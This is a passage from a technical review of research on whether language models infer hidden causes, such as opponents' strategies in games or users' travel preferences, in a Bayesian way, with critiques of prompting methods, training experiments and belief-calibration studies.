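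A researcher could apply the same test to card games by replacing "raise", "bluff" and "aggressive" with invented words and explaining the rules. If the model's inferences about an opponent got worse, the model was probably relying on familiar statements about poker.

Other studies have tested directly for the effects of memorised text. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether models could reproduce parts of well-known causal graphs from memory, and concluded that benchmarks based on these graphs do not reliably measure reasoning. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on questions about texts published after the models' release, and compared the results with those from older benchmarks. The comparisons support the view that models mostly reuse causal knowledge from training.

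But simple repetition doesn't explain everything. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models did no better on causal questions about texts in their training data than on questions about other texts. This evidence isn't decisive, since a model may need to see a text a hundred times or more to memorise it reliably.

Clarke and colleagues give a different version of the objection, in which models learn patterns in how a benchmark's questions are generated. Small open models scored 52% to 64% on CLadder before training on 2,000 example questions, and all scored above 80% afterward. When the researchers removed the background and the causal graph from the questions, five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points overall. When they removed all the probabilities, which made the questions impossible to answer by calculation, the models still scored well above chance.

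The last result is the most damaging, because correct reasoning could not supply the missing numbers. The small effect of removing the graph is weaker evidence when the questions are about explaining away. Those questions are about associations, so the stated probabilities may be enough to answer them without the graph.

Clarke and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 50% on CounterBench, a similar set of questions about what would have happened under different conditions. They take this as evidence that success on CLadder doesn't carry over. But the older GPT-4o scored 52.2% in their study, which asked for one-word answers, and 75.8% in *CounterBench* (2025) when a prompt guided it through the causal steps. The prompt or the answer format therefore probably explains some of the failure.

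Training experiments offer evidence against the strongest form of the parrot objection. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) trained models on artificial causal systems whose variables had meaningless names. The systems were computer programs, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer to any question about them. Some questions required abduction, which means working back from observed outcomes to the unobserved inputs that produced them, as a player does when inferring an opponent's cards from their bets. The training also improved the models' answers about medical systems they had not seen, which is hard to explain as recall of medical facts.

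In these problems, the model receives the rules of the system, but a card player usually also has to discover the opponent's rules, which is harder. *ReplaySCM* (2026) gave leading models the results of interventions on an unknown system and had them write a program that reproduced it. The models often identified some of the causal links but struggled to recover the exact rules, especially when the prompt didn't reveal the order in which the variables affected one another. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested models on open-ended questions about hypothetical changes to the world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best but were still far from perfect.

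When a model infers the hidden cause of an opponent's actions, reliance on familiar text is most likely to distort the likelihoods. BIDDER's poker prompt doesn't explain how the opponent plays, so the model must rely on what it has learned about poker, where a raise often signals a strong hand. This is a sensible starting assumption about human players, but it is wrong for the random player in BIDDER's tests. A model could discover the mistake only by comparing that player's bets with the cards the player later showed.

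## Prompts that make a model form and test hypotheses about an opponent

BIDDER prompts the model to choose one hidden state and plan around it, but never checks that choice against the opponent's later moves. Other methods have the model spell out more of the inference, and some test each guess against later moves. A Bayesian update needs a list of hypotheses, the likelihood of the observed action under each one, and a rule for combining them. The prompt's author or an ordinary program may supply some of these, so a good result is evidence only about the parts the model supplied.

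### Asking what an action would be worth

Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023), in *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, wrote prompts for small games with hidden information. In one game, a player called Bob sees which of two states the world is in and chooses an action. The model sees Bob's action and both players' payoffs, but not the state, and has to reply. A program turns two very simple games into worked examples, and the model follows the same steps in a new game:

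1. List the possible hidden states.
2. For each state, work out what Bob's action would be worth to Bob.
3. Compare these values and form a belief about the state.
4. Choose the reply with the highest payoff given that belief.

The model takes its hypotheses from the description of the game and compares them in writing, using payoffs in place of likelihoods. This can favour the wrong state, because the likelihood of an action also depends on what the alternative would have earned. Suppose that Bob's action earns him 6 points in the first state, where his other action would earn 8, and 4 points in the second state, where the other would earn 1. The published procedure compares 6 with 4 and favours the first state. But if Bob wants points, he would have chosen the other action in the first state, so his action is evidence for the second. If the probability of each action is proportional to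 the exponential of its payoff, a common assumption, the likelihood of Bob's action is 0.12 in the first state and 0.95 in the second, a ratio of about 8 to 1 in favour of the second.

Gandhi and colleagues also tested the prompt without the belief step, using an OpenAI model trained on code. In 15 games with new payoffs, an extra hidden state or an extra action, the model chose the best reply 14 times with the step and 7 times without it. In games where the opponent's messages might be dishonest, it scored 50 out of 50 with the step and 33 without it. The step clearly helps, but removing it also removes the only demonstration of how to deal with hidden information. The experiment therefore shows that the model can follow a method of inference, but not whether it already had one.

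Eleven people then negotiated with the model over hats, books and balls. The model averaged 7.6 points with belief tracking, 6.7 without it and 4.8 with no written reasoning. Each version played only about 33 negotiations, so the 0.9-point difference is weak evidence that belief tracking helps.

### Predicting the opponent in a separate call

K-Level Reasoning has the model predict each opponent's move without first listing hypotheses. A program opens a new session for each opponent and supplies the current situation and that opponent's past moves. In a final call, the model receives all the predictions and chooses its own move. At greater depth, the model first predicts, in each opponent's session, what that opponent expects from others. The model never writes down a strategy, a likelihood or a posterior, so any inference about an opponent's strategy happens within the prediction.

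Zhang and colleagues tested K-Level Reasoning with GPT-4 in a game where five players each choose a number from 1 to 100, and the number closest to 80% of the average wins. GPT-4 won 65% of rounds on average with K-Level Reasoning and 16% with a prompt that only asked for a number. It won 40% with a prompt that had it predict the other players' choices and choose its own number in the same call. Comparing this prompt with K-Level Reasoning is the nearest thing to an ablation, but both include a prediction and differ in whether it is made in a separate call. In an auction game where players bid for water to survive ten days, GPT-4 lasted 9.0 rounds on average with K-Level Reasoning, 6.2 with the same-call prompt, and 6.5 with a prompt that asked for no prediction.

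In the number game, the method also uses about four times as much text as the same-call prompt. But a method in which the model repeatedly revised its own answer used even more text and won only 37% of rounds, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gain.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked the error in the predicted average over the ten rounds of the number game. K-Level Reasoning started with a smaller error than the same-call prompt, and its predictions converged quickly and were very accurate in the second half. Zhang and colleagues read this as support for their argument that the model's posterior concentrates on the opponent's strategy. But the first-round advantage can't come from the record of play, because there are no earlier rounds. The game also becomes easier to predict as the numbers fall. If the average starts at 40 and drops by a fifth each round, a player who predicts the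 previous average will be off by 8 in the second round and by 1.3 in the tenth.

Another difficulty is that the opponents were also GPT-4, with different prompts, so a fresh session could predict them fairly well by making the choice it would make itself. Tests against simple programs rule out this explanation. When four programs all chose the previous round's winning target, K-Level Reasoning won 75% of rounds, the same-call prompt 6%, and no other method more than 27%. This is the best evidence that the separate calls use the opponents' records. When the programs added a little random noise to the same rule, K-Level Reasoning won only 18%, about as often as several simpler methods. However, its predictions may not have been much worse, because noise makes winning partly a matter of luck.

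### Keeping the hypothesis that predicts best

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, had the model put its hypotheses into words, such as "the opponent counters my last move", and then test them. On each round:

1. The model reads the record and the best earlier hypotheses, and writes a new hypothesis.
2. In separate calls, it predicts the opponent's next behaviour under the new hypothesis and under each of the five best earlier ones.
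3. A program compares the predictions with what the opponent does and updates a value for each hypothesis.
4. When a hypothesis reaches a value of 0.7, the model plans with it and stops writing new ones until the value falls below 0.7 again.

If no hypothesis has reached the threshold, the model plans with the newest. The scoring rule comes from a psychological theory of conditioning:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

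*V* is the value of a hypothesis, *r* is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and α is 0.3. Cross and colleagues say the method approximates choosing the hypothesis with the highest posterior, with the model's background knowledge as part of the prior. The model generates the hypotheses and predictions, and the program updates *V*.

The values can diverge from a posterior within three rounds. Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors and the two hypotheses are "copies the player's last move" and "always plays rock". For the Bayesian calculation, assume equal priors and an opponent who follows their rule 90% of the time and plays each of the other two moves 5% of the time.

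| Round | Player's last move | Opponent plays | Value of "copies" | Value of "always rock" | Posterior for "copies" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | paper | paper | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | rock | rock | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 3 | scissors | rock | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

In round 2 both hypotheses predict rock, so the move leaves the posterior unchanged, but both values rise. By the end each hypothesis has made one wrong prediction. A Bayesian is undecided, but the scoring rule gives "always rock" the higher value because its mistake is older. The rule keeps 70% of the old value each round, so its effective window is about three rounds. This is the same kind of discounting as in the decaying counts fitted to coin flips, here with γ = 0.7. Cross and colleagues point out that it is useful against opponents who change strategy.

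The rule also treats every prediction as either right or wrong. In the betting game, the hypothesis "aggressive" predicts a raise every time and is right 70% of the time against an aggressive opponent. Its value averages 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 and passes the threshold only after a lucky run of correct predictions. A hypothesis must be right 85% of the time for its value to average 0.7, so the method suits opponents who follow nearly deterministic rules.

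Cross and colleagues tested their method on four games from Melting Pot, a collection of multiplayer environments, with bots that followed 30 different combinations of strategies. In a two-player version of rock-paper-scissors played on a map, the method earned more than every other method in all nine scenarios. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a system trained by reinforcement learning earned more overall. Cross and colleagues suggest that this system collected resources more efficiently, and report that their method often found good hypotheses in this game.

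The ablations used the two-player game. Without scoring hypotheses, the model had to guess the opponent's strategy afresh each round, which GPT-4 did correctly only some of the time. Scoring brought average rewards above 10 in every scenario. Showing the model its best earlier hypotheses helped most against a bot that countered the player's previous move. Rewards were near zero or negative while the model was still searching and stayed high once a hypothesis had passed the threshold. Part of the rise just before the threshold results from the scoring method, because a hypothesis needs a run of correct predictions to pass, so the high rewards afterwards are better evidence that the hypothesis was useful.

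### When the right hypothesis never comes up

A follow-up, *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025), separated the steps more cleanly. It ran the method with GPT-4o in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, for 300 rounds against each of seven bots. Each bot followed its rule 90% of the time. Some rules depended only on the last move, others on whether the bot had just won, lost or tied, and one on both the last result and the bot's previous change of move.

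The full method won 74% to 77% of rounds against three of the four simplest bots, where chance is 33%. With only step-by-step reasoning about the next move and no hypotheses, the model won 14% to 50% of rounds against the simple bots. Against the bots that reacted to results, even the full method did only slightly better than chance.

The researchers then replaced the model's hypotheses with a correct description of the bot's rule. The model won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven bots, so it could apply most rules once it had them. It did nearly as well in another version, where it received descriptions of all seven rules and had to find the right one by the usual scoring. The predictions and scoring were therefore good enough, and the model's difficulty was thinking of the right hypothesis. The exception was the seventh bot, whose description listed nine conditions in 352 words.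 The model did poorly against it even with the description.

In Bayesian terms this is a failure of coverage. Keeping one hypothesis instead of none helped a lot, but keeping more than one didn't help further. Making the model's output more random made its play worse. A hint to notice whether the opponent's changes of move depended on the last result raised the win rate against the two bots that reacted to results to 67% and 72%. Much like a better prior, the hint directed the model toward the right kind of rule without revealing either bot's rule. The samples were small, with three runs per condition in the main comparison.

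### From a correct hypothesis to a good move

A correct hypothesis can still lead to poor play if the model looks only one round ahead. *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model* (Liu, Zhang and Wen, 2026) describes this problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 6 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 10 while the cooperator gets nothing. The opponent copied the model's last move, except in the tenth and final round, when it always defected. Constant defection earns 28 points against this opponent (10 + 9 × 2), while cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 56. A model using the original Hypothetical Minds method ended up defecting constantly, although the copying rule is simple to state and test.

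Their extension, Reflective Hypothetical Mind, predicts the opponent's next move by a vote among the three best hypotheses and has the model review its own play. After each round, the model calculates its regret, the difference between the best payoff available against the opponent's actual move and the payoff it received. It then uses the prediction and the regret to revise its strategy. With GPT-4o, the extended method restored cooperation with the copying opponent and had the highest average payoff against every opponent in rock-paper-scissors.

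The regret formula can't have restored cooperation, because it would discourage cooperation if used literally. With the opponent's move held fixed, defection always gives a higher payoff, so its regret is always zero, while cooperation has a regret of 4 or 2. The model's written reflection on earlier rounds is a likelier explanation.

The comparison with the original method doesn't isolate inference either, since both versions form and score hypotheses. Against opponents who always played the same move in rock-paper-scissors, the two versions earned similar amounts. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o with no added steps did best against three of the six opponents, so explicit hypotheses weren't always needed. The paper also gives a proof that the extended method converges, but the proof assumes that the opponent's strategy never changes and that the hypotheses include a correct description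 of it. The proof therefore doesn't apply to changing opponents, which the method was designed to handle, or to cases where the hypotheses don't include a correct one, as happened in the rock-paper-scissors study.

### Reading preferences from offers

In a negotiation, the hidden cause of an offer is how much the other side values each item. Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, had eight models infer these preferences from up to 20 rounds of offers. The offers came from 60 simulated negotiations between programs. In a holiday negotiation, for example, the issues might be destination and accommodation, and the possible values might include Paris and a hostel. The total worth of an offer *o* is

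$$U(o) = \sum_i W_i\, V_i(o)$$

where *W* is the weight of an issue and *V* is the worth, from 0 to 1, of the value offered on it.

The prompt lists the opponent's offers with the time remaining at each one. It also contains a template with a blank for every weight and value, and a program rejects answers that don't fill in every blank. This makes the answers easy to score, but the template has no place for uncertainty, so the model has to give one number per blank even if the offers fit several sets of preferences.

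The prompt also includes guidance on interpreting the evidence: early offers reflect what the opponent really wants, later ones show concessions, and an issue on which the opponent rarely changes position is important. These are likelihoods expressed in words, and they closely resemble the assumptions in one of the two simple programs the researchers used for comparison. That program increases an issue's weight whenever the opponent repeats its position on it, by more in early rounds, and counts how often each value appears.

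Kuru and colleagues ranked every possible deal by the inferred preferences and by the real ones, then measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement. Across five negotiation scenarios, the models' average correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.85. They conclude that the models generally did better than the simple programs in most scenarios, but the counting program averaged 0.78 over the five scenarios, while the best language model, o4-mini, averaged 0.76. Its lead comes mostly from one scenario with strongly opposed interests, where the counting program scored 0.90.

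Some models were better at estimating how much each deal was worth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical error was about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for the counting program and 0.20 for the other program. The models can therefore turn the stated rules into sensible numbers. The study has no prompt without those rules, so it doesn't show whether the models could work out for themselves what a repeated offer means.

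### Letting a program apply Bayes' rule

Several systems leave the update to a program, which can do it exactly. One is LAIP, introduced in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025). Inverse planning means inferring the goals and beliefs that would make someone's actions sensible. The model first lists hypotheses about what a person wants. Then, in a separate call for each hypothesis, it estimates how likely the person would be to take each available action if that hypothesis were true. Once the person acts, the program multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the likelihood of that action and rescales the results to sum to one.

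In the first test, someone walks between rooms to choose a Chinese, Mexican or Japanese restaurant, and must enter certain rooms to see whether some of the restaurants are open. The person passes the Chinese restaurant, finds the Japanese one closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The path suggests a preference for Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. Using GPT-4o and 20 initially equally likely hypotheses, LAIP gave this hypothesis a posterior probability of 48%. The figure was 12% when GPT-4o had to go through all the steps in a single prompt, and 1% when it answered directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open but the person walked away from it, LAIP gave the same hypothesis only 0.3%.

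The second test compared the answers of up to seven language models on ten paths with those of an exact Bayesian program that had its own fixed assumptions about how people move. It included the most informative ablation of any study here, because it varied what carried out each part of the inference.

| Likelihoods | Posterior | Models whose answers correlated significantly with the exact ones |
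|---|---|---|
| Model, one call per hypothesis | Program | 7 of 7 |
| Model, one call per hypothesis | Model | 3 of 7 |
| Model, all steps in one call | Model | 2 of 6 |
| No separate step, reasoning in writing | Model | 0 of 6 |
| No separate step, direct answer | Model | 0 of 6 |

For GPT-4o, it made no difference whether the program or the model calculated the posterior, so its improvement came from estimating the likelihoods separately. For two of the smaller models, Mixtral and Gemma 2, the program's arithmetic made a significant difference. Success with the full system is therefore evidence that a model can judge what a person would do under a given hypothesis, but not that it updates its beliefs correctly, because the program would do that correctly whatever numbers the model supplied. The second row of the table tests the model's updating, but only as written arithmetic on likelihoods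 it has been given.

The accuracy of the likelihoods matters a great deal because the program multiplies them. Suppose a model estimates the raise rates in the two-type betting game at 60% and 40% instead of 70% and 30%. After raise, raise, call, raise, the program would give "aggressive" a probability of 0.69 instead of 0.84. With rates of 90% and 10%, it would give 0.99. The program applies Bayes' rule correctly in both cases, but the error from the wrong rates grows as the record gets longer.

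Gelpí and colleagues also tried LAIP on questions about people searching for objects in an apartment. It raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.0% to 67.5%, while humans scored 74.0%. Accuracy rose from 2.7% to 80.4% on questions where the person's beliefs had changed along the way, but only from 42.7% to 46.6% where the person held a false belief. Exact updating can't help much if the model misjudges what someone with a false belief would do.

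Other hybrids work similarly. In *AutoToM* (2025), a language model proposes a small set of possible beliefs and goals and estimates each conditional probability, and a Bayesian calculation combines these probabilities. The system in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) sums a language model's log-likelihoods for each action over many steps and selects the hypothesis with the highest total. A player who acted on that hypothesis alone would risk the same losses as one who acted on BIDDER's single best guess.

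A program can also choose the response. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation*, did this in MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game. A language model describes the opponent's strategy by filling in six features, such as how many workers gather resources and whether the opponent is aggressive. A neural network trained on the results of earlier battles then finds the strategy most likely to beat it. The whole system, including the trained network and a set of expert tips, improved performance by 85% over the baselines, so this figure doesn't measure how accurately the language model recognised strategies.

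### Exposing an inference or causing one

A prompt exposes an inference if it leads the model to report or use something it had already inferred while reading the record. It causes the inference if the model makes it only because it has to write out hypotheses, predictions or calculations. The difference may not matter to someone who wants to win at cards, but only an exposed inference supports the claim that the model was already inferring the opponent's strategy implicitly.

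Most of these methods seem to cause the inference rather than reveal it. Gandhi and colleagues demonstrate the procedure, Kuru and colleagues explain in their prompt what the evidence means, and LAIP breaks the problem into questions that the model wouldn't otherwise face one at a time. In the rock-paper-scissors study, GPT-4o with no written reasoning won no more often than chance against six of the seven bots. This doesn't prove that it inferred nothing, since it might have anticipated the bot's move and failed to choose the move that beats it.

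Results against the remaining bot, which copied the player's last move, seem to suggest the opposite. GPT-4o beat this bot more often than chance only when the model answered without written reasoning. With the full method, it won less often than chance and often wrote that the bot was playing the move that beats the player's last one. Perhaps the model had picked up the pattern and then described it wrongly. But it may instead have had a habit of cycling through rock, paper, scissors in the order of the game's name. That beats a copier every time, because each move beats the one before it, and requires no insight into the opponent. The model's moves against the other bots would show whether it had this habit.

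A better test would put the question after the record. In GPT-style models, the activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point, so the question can't affect the activations over the record. Researchers could train a probe on those activations to predict the opponent's strategy, and compare it with an equally simple predictor trained on the raw moves, as Sobotka and colleagues did. If the probe beat that predictor only after the model had written out its hypotheses, the prompt probably caused the inference. The prompt probably revealed an inference the model had already made if the probe beat the predictor earlier and the written hypotheses made the same mistakes as the probe on the same records.

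The model might also infer the strategy again from the listed moves instead of using its earlier inference. Researchers could test this by altering the activations over the record to indicate a different strategy, without changing the words. If the written hypothesis changed to match, the model would be using its earlier inference. An instruction placed before the record has to be considered separately because it can change how the model processes every move. Most of the studies here relied on OpenAI models whose activations outside researchers can't inspect, so the test needs an open model. Llama 3 would be a good choice because the full Hypothetical Minds method beat the copying bot when it used that model.

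## How a model's stated beliefs respond to evidence

The simplest way to find out what a model infers about a hidden cause is to ask the model. Researchers can ask again after each piece of evidence and compare the changes in its answers with those that Bayes' rule requires. One series of experiments does this with a travel assistant that sees a person's choices but not the preferences behind them.

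### Learning a traveller's preferences

In *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2024) tested Google's Gemma 2 models as flight-booking assistants. The models did much worse than an ideal Bayesian and did not improve as they saw more of the user's choices. A follow-up, *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), tested more models and looked for a way to improve their performance.

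In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A simulated user chooses the flight *o* with the highest score

$$r(o) = \theta_1 \phi_1(o) + \theta_2 \phi_2(o) + \theta_3 \phi_3(o) + \theta_4 \phi_4(o)$$

where each φ is a feature on a scale from 0 to 1. Each weight θ takes one of five values from −1, a strong preference for low values, to 1, a strong preference for high ones. Leaving out the user who doesn't care about anything, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users.

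The ideal Bayesian assistant starts by treating all 624 candidate sets of weights as equally likely. The likelihood of a choice is 1 for weights that would have produced it and 0 for all others, so each choice eliminates some candidates. The assistant then averages the remaining candidates' weights and recommends the flight with the highest score under that average.

After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistants on 100 new sets of flights, where random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The Bayesian assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B scored 37% both times. Llama 3 70B did best among the language models, rising from 45% to 58%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%. Human volunteers in the same role rose from 39% to 47%. Gemma 2 did no better with 30 rounds, and neither describing the flights numerically nor asking for step-by-step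 reasoning made much difference.

A model with a good prior can perform well without updating on evidence. When 500 real people took the role of the user, the untrained models did well from the first recommendation but didn't improve over the rounds. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to most people having predictable preferences, such as for cheaper flights. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* likewise reports that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. A single accuracy figure for these users would have made the models look good at inferring preferences.

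### Training on guesses instead of correct answers

Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each simulated user. In one version, the assistant in the conversations always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, which they call Bayesian teaching, it recommended the Bayesian assistant's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives accuracy in percent after one round and after five.

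| Model | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 57 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 38 | 48 → 62 | 57 → 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 → 37 | 43 → 53 | 55 → 68 |

Surprisingly, models learned more from the Bayesian assistant's guesses, some of which were wrong, than from correct answers. Occasional errors might stop a model from memorising its training data, but they do not seem to explain the benefit on their own. When Qiu and colleagues replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, Gemma 2 reached only 45% accuracy. The assistant's prior matched the simulated users exactly, which helped, but most of the benefit remained without that match. Models trained with a prior taken from Gemma 2's own stated beliefs reached 71%, and those trained with a prior opposed to it reached 66%.

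A more likely reason is that the correct answer depends on facts the conversation hasn't yet revealed. Suppose the user's choices so far fit two sets of preferences, which favour different flights in the next round. The correct answer is then one flight in some conversations and the other flight in others, though the evidence is the same. The Bayesian guess is the same every time, so it is a less noisy training signal of what the evidence supports. In theory, a model trained on enough correct answers would learn the right probabilities, as in ordinary next-word prediction. But Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement from more examples, so a larger dataset may not close the gap in practice.

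Tsvilodub and colleagues later found that the Gemma 2 model trained on guesses agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model, as Bayes' rule requires here. The model trained on guesses also made more sensible mistakes. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model.

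Training on Bayesian guesses about flights also improved the models' scores on other tasks. In a similar task with hotels, the trained models scored 59% to 66%, compared with 36% to 41% without the training. In a shopping task with real products, they scored 69% to 73%, compared with 43% to 59% for untrained models and 81% to 84% for models trained directly on shopping. The shopping task has no known exact Bayesian answer, so this result shows that the models used feedback better, but not how closely they followed Bayes' rule.

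The trained Gemma 2 beat its Bayesian teacher when simulated users made choices that contradicted their own preferences between 10% and 60% of the time. The teacher's likelihood gives zero probability to any preferences that don't fit a choice, so a single careless choice can permanently eliminate the true ones. A Bayesian assistant that allowed for mistakes would avoid this problem.

### Asking the assistant what the user wants

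Recommendations show a model's beliefs only indirectly, so Qiu and colleagues also had the simulated user ask the model to rate each of the user's preferences on a five-point scale, which for price runs from cheap flights to expensive ones. They fed the answers into the Bayesian assistant's decision procedure and checked how often it chose the right flight. With untrained Gemma 2's answers, it did so 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the model's own recommendations. Accuracy also rose from 42% to 50% for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so all three models had inferred more about the user than they used in their recommendations.

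Another test supports this. When Qiu and colleagues put the correct posterior into Gemma 2's prompt in words, its own recommendations were still right only 38% of the time, so its main difficulty with recommendations was not a lack of information about the user. The accuracy of flights derived from its answers rose to 62%, still well below the 81% possible with the correct posterior. Some of that gap may come from turning numbers into words and back.

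The results also depended on how the model's beliefs were elicited. For open models, the researchers usually read the probabilities that the network gave to the answers 1 to 5. When they instead had Gemma 2 write out a probability for each answer, the flights derived from its stated beliefs were right 41% of the time instead of 48%. Both methods measure beliefs about one feature at a time, so neither can capture a belief such as "this user cares about either price or stops, but not both".

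After Bayesian teaching, the recommendations of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 matched the user preferences they stated 81% of the time, up from 46% and 32%. In the third model, Qwen 2.5, the training raised the accuracy of recommendations to 68%, but flights derived from the preferences it stated stayed near chance at 36%. Its statements about the user therefore reflected almost none of what it had learned.

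### Guessing a poker hand

In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 stated beliefs about the opponent's hand in two-player poker from Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model. They compared these beliefs with two reference posteriors.

The first, the card-only posterior, uses just the cards. In Texas Hold'em, for instance, a player who has seen only their own two cards faces 1,225 possible hands, all equally likely. Adding up the hands in each category gives the chance of a pair, a strong hand or "trash". The second, the strategy-aware posterior, starts from the same counts and multiplies them by the probability that the opponent would have acted as they did with each hand. Suppose that 66% of hands are trash, and that the opponent raises with 20% of trash hands and 60% of the others. After a raise, the probability of trash is

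$$\frac{0.66 \times 0.20}{0.66 \times 0.20 + 0.34 \times 0.60} \approx 0.39$$

The card-only posterior would still be 0.66, because the raise has no effect on it.

The model's beliefs were closer to the card-only posterior, which suggests that it made little use of the opponent's actions. But the difference was small, at 0.014 on a scale where 0 means two distributions are identical. The result also doesn't show that the model counted the cards, since it gave trash hands a probability of 17% when the reference figure was 66%. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect, which means failing to account for how common something is to begin with. In the example above, a player who started at 17% would put the chance of trash at only 6% after the raise, and would pass up many profitable bluffs.

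The updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06. Ilanyan and Jain call this belief inertia, although the beliefs did move, by nearly the same amount whether the evidence was strong or weak. A wrong prior can't explain this, because the prior doesn't affect the size of the updates in log odds. The model might have assumed a different playing style from the one used in the strategy-aware posterior, but the style would have to be very different to make the correlation so low.

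### Naming a rule

The hidden cause can also be a rule, and researchers can test whether the model can state it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models predicted new cases fairly well from labelled examples, but the rules they stated did little better than guessing. For 32% to 39% of the cases that a model had predicted correctly, the rule it stated gave the wrong answer. Accuracy was much higher when the prompt contained the true rule, so difficulty applying rules can't alone explain the poor results.

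To find out what was missing, Liu and colleagues revealed parts of the rule. When told which attributes mattered, the models completed 19% to 84% of the rules that required every condition to hold. The same hint didn't help at all with rules that required any one condition or a minimum number of conditions. Step-by-step reasoning and repeated self-correction didn't reliably help either.

When the prompt gave both the relevant attributes and their required levels, the models stated 81% to 100% of the "every condition" and "any condition" rules correctly, but for these two kinds of rule the hint contains the whole answer, so a model only has to copy it. When the hint also included one wrong level for each attribute, success fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model and rule type. Llama-3.1-70B's success on "any condition" rules fell to 38%, from between 88% and 100%. The prompt still contained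 enough examples to expose the error, so the models mostly followed the hint without checking it against them. A prompt that suggests a type of opponent could mislead a model in the same way.

### Four ways to reach the wrong probability

A stated probability can be wrong because of a wrong prior, a wrong likelihood, a mistake in the calculation or a poor report of a correct result. One answer is rarely enough to tell these causes apart. In the two-type betting game, for example, the correct probability of "aggressive" after raise, raise, call, raise is 0.84, but each of the faults in the table leads to about 0.70.

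| Fault | No actions | Raise | Raise, raise | Raise, raise, call, raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Prior of 0.30 for "aggressive" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Raise rates of 60% and 40% instead of 70% and 30% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Overlooks the last raise | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Gives the likelier type's raise rate, not the type's probability | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

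The full series of stated beliefs distinguishes four kinds of error. A wrong prior shows up before the model sees any evidence. Wrong raise rates change the size of every step in log odds, while an oversight changes only one step. Confusion about the question can make the answer stop changing.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) uses such steps to define the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, a score for how well changes in a model's probabilities follow the theorem. In five families of models trained only to predict text, the paper found that larger and more capable models scored higher. Sobotka and colleagues apply the same score to games, taking the likelihoods from the opponent's own action probabilities. A low score in these games could reflect the model's wrong estimate of how the opponent plays, even if the model combined the evidence correctly.

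Researchers can state the prior and the likelihoods in the prompt, as Filbry and colleagues did in their protein task, to remove doubt about both. Any error must then come from reading the problem, calculating or reporting. Letting the model run code shows how much of the error comes from calculation.

Poor reporting is harder to isolate, because nobody can observe the "true" belief that a report should match. One approach is to check whether a model's answers agree with one another. Filbry and colleagues asked models about future events and checked whether the answers allowed a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If a model gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, its probabilities imply that 1.10 is a fair price for two bets that together return exactly 1. When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, such contradictions appeared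 in more than half of the 30 scenarios for nearly every combination of model and rule of probability. When they asked all the related questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

Asking a model about each hypothesis in a separate session may produce inconsistent probabilities. Rescaling them to sum to one doesn't correct the ratios between them. Agreement within a single chat is weaker evidence of a stable belief than agreement across sessions, since the model can adjust its later answers to match earlier ones. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses a check that also doesn't require a known correct answer. It tests whether a model's current probability equals the average of the probabilities it would give after learning some further fact, weighted by how likely each version of that fact is.

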